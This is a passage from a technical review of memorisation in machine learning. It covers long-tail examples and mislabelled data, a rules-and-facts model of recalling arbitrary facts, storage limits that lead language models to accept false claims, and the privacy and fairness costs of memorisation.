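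Removing an image also differs from declining to memorise it. The removal experiments show that the images are useful, but not that a learner must fit the mislabelled ones to benefit from the rest. That further claim assumes that the learner can't tell mislabelled images from useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, similarly notes that useless and useful rare examples have equally high memorisation scores, and differ only in whether they improve the prediction for some test example. Additional evidence can sometimes separate them. Bathula and Joshi's ranking of images by their gradients picked out mostly mislabelled ones, although their dataset contained far more human errors than an ordinary benchmark. A learner with such a method could skip some wrong labels and keep the rare, correctly labelled examples.

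*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, expresses doubt that the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. The image pairs partly answer this doubt, at least for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The survey adds that memorising mistakes may hurt when there are many of them, which agrees with Feldman's own account.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that the benefit is larger than this argument implies, because a model can combine what it has memorised. Memorising a rare example would then help with new examples that share only some of its features, as well as with others of the same kind.

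### A rule and a list of facts

Some facts are worth memorising even if they don't help a model predict anything else. A model can't work out the name of France's capital from other capitals, but it should still give it when asked. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) therefore treats recall as a goal in its own right. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's study of when to stop training used the same model but examined only test error.

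As in that study, a share ε of the labels is random and the others follow a linear rule, but here the random labels stand for arbitrary facts. The random labels are not marked, so the training data look exactly like data in which a share ε/2 of the labels is wrong. Only the scoring differs, because the learner must return the assigned labels of the facts it trained on as well as achieve a low error on new inputs labelled by the rule.

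A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts. Even if it found the true rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, since their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Adjusting the weights to fit the facts moves them away from the rule. Changing the penalty on large weights trades error on the rule against error on the facts, and no setting makes both low.

Kernel regression can do better, because the linear part of its similarity score, of strength μ₁, can learn the rule while the nonlinear part, of strength μ⋆, stores the facts. With squared error, the penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is

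**μ₁² × (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²,**

or zero if this is negative. It is zero for exactly those kernels for which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found training to the end best, so these kernels recall every fact at their lowest error on the rule. When 20% of the labels are facts, the bracket is about 1.45. A kernel with μ₁² = 1 and μ⋆² = 1.45 then combines perfect recall with the lowest error on the rule that any kernel in the family can reach. With μ⋆² = 0.5, a kernel can reach the same error, but only with a penalty of 0.95, which makes it forget some facts.

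A kernel can recall every fact with little extra error on the rule. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best-balanced kernel has an error of 20.84% on the rule, while the best possible method, which need not recall anything, has 20.08%. The ratio between the two errors grows with more data. A hundred times as many examples would eventually cut the kernel's error to a tenth, but the best possible error to a hundredth. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still recall the facts. With the hinge loss, another common choice, the kernel that learns the rule best falls slightly short of perfect recall.

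They then used the CIFAR-10 cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars from the stopping-time study, treating the cars' labels as the facts. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were cars. They trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, each with about 2.7 million parameters, then froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with penalties from zero to infinity. This shows how much of the rule and of the facts a linear readout can get from the same features.

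With random, untrained features, the readout with the lowest test error failed to reproduce a substantial share of the cars' labels. Training the two-layer network improved both test error and recall, but some of the trade-off remained. With the four-layer network, the readout with the lowest test error on new cats and dogs still gave every training car its assigned label. This result held on average over five training runs, all on the same images and labels. It doesn't show that depth was responsible, because the networks also differed in other ways. The test set again contained no new cars.

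### Facts in language models

Language models often see a given text only a few times in training, so they need not fit all their training text exactly. The long-tail argument can still apply, because a model can fit many examples it could not have predicted even if it doesn't interpolate the whole training set. *Memorization in deep learning* describes counterfactual memorisation, which extends the memorisation score to text. In text, a single example might be a person's birthday that appears in one document.

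A model that has learned what a type of fact looks like, but has not stored the particular fact it needs, may produce a plausible falsehood. Farné and colleagues give an example from a conversation Zdeborová had with ChatGPT-4o in early 2025, which led to the idea for their rules-and-facts model. The chatbot cited a 2022 paper by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen on a similar model. All three are real researchers who could well have written such a paper, but it does not exist.

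Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, work out how much a model must store to avoid such errors. In their simplest setting, the true claims are a random selection from a far longer list of plausible ones, and the model sees every true claim in training. It scores each claim and accepts those above a threshold. If the scores contain at most b bits of information per true claim, and the threshold is low enough to accept all the true claims, then the model also accepts at least a share 2^−b of the false ones. Each extra bit per true claim can at best halve the number of false claims accepted. A stricter threshold can reduce that number further only by rejecting some true claims as well. With 10 bits per true claim, the minimum share of false claims accepted is 1 in 1,024 if the model accepts every true claim, and about 1 in 3,200 if it accepts 90% of them.

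Rules and facts share a model's limited storage. Xu and colleagues divide the information a model stores about its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that the rules don't determine, and a record of which examples were in the training set. Only the last part is needed to produce a generalisation gap. A model can therefore have a small gap and have learned the rules well, but still label many false claims as true because it has too little storage left for the facts.

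Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or 10 bits for each of 2.5 billion facts. If rules took up 30% of that capacity, 7 bits per fact would remain, and the minimum share of false claims accepted would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. For a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, the number of wrong dates accepted per person would rise from about 0.4 to almost 3. These are lower limits, and a trained model may use its capacity less well. A model that can look facts up in an external source needs to store fewer of them.

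Xu and colleagues studied this competition by training small transformers, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, on an invented world of entities and relations. Some facts were arbitrary, and others followed from them by rules such as "the mother of someone's father is their grandmother". With model size and the number of facts fixed, models generally accepted more false claims when the number of rules rose from 16 or 256 to 6,400. Smaller models did best when a moderate share of the training facts were derived, while larger ones were less sensitive to that share and could avoid accepting false claims altogether.

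These experiments use a strict measure. The threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring true fact, whether arbitrary or derived, so a single badly learned rule can lower it and let in many false claims about facts the model knows well. The increase with more rules might partly come from this rather than from a loss of stored facts. Xu and colleagues also did not measure how much information their models held about each part.

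### Privacy and other costs

A model that memorises an example can also reveal it. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's output to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. Researchers have extracted secrets they had planted in the training text of language models.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the trained model's behaviour. In the version Feldman analyses, changing one training label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. This bound directly limits memorisation. If an example has one of ten possible labels and the other data give no information about which, a private learner can fit it with a probability of at most about e^ε/10, which is 27% for ε = 1. A learner without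 this restriction could fit it every time.

The long-tail argument implies that private training must lose some accuracy. Feldman cites 2017 results by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, in which private training lowered the accuracy of the same models from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of street numbers. Better techniques may close part of the gap, but not the part that comes from rare examples.

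The loss of accuracy is also uneven. Feldman calculated the minimum increase in test error from capping every memorisation score at 0.5, for data with ten classes and a long tail of rare kinds of example.

| Kinds | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

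If the first two rows describe two groups of people in one dataset, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one. In the third row, a more varied group also loses more accuracy, even with the same number of examples. The same pattern appears in experiments with differential privacy and with compression, which shrinks a trained model and so leaves it less room to memorise.

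Memorising examples can also make a network repeat errors from its training data. Nakkiran and Bansal's network repeated its wrong labels on new cats, even though most of the cats in its training data were labelled correctly. For a rare kind of example, there may be no correct majority. If a language model is trained on only one document about an obscure person, and that document gives the wrong date of birth, the model has no correct date to learn from. By Feldman's argument, it should still learn the date, because most such dates are right, but it will then repeat the mistake whenever someone asks.
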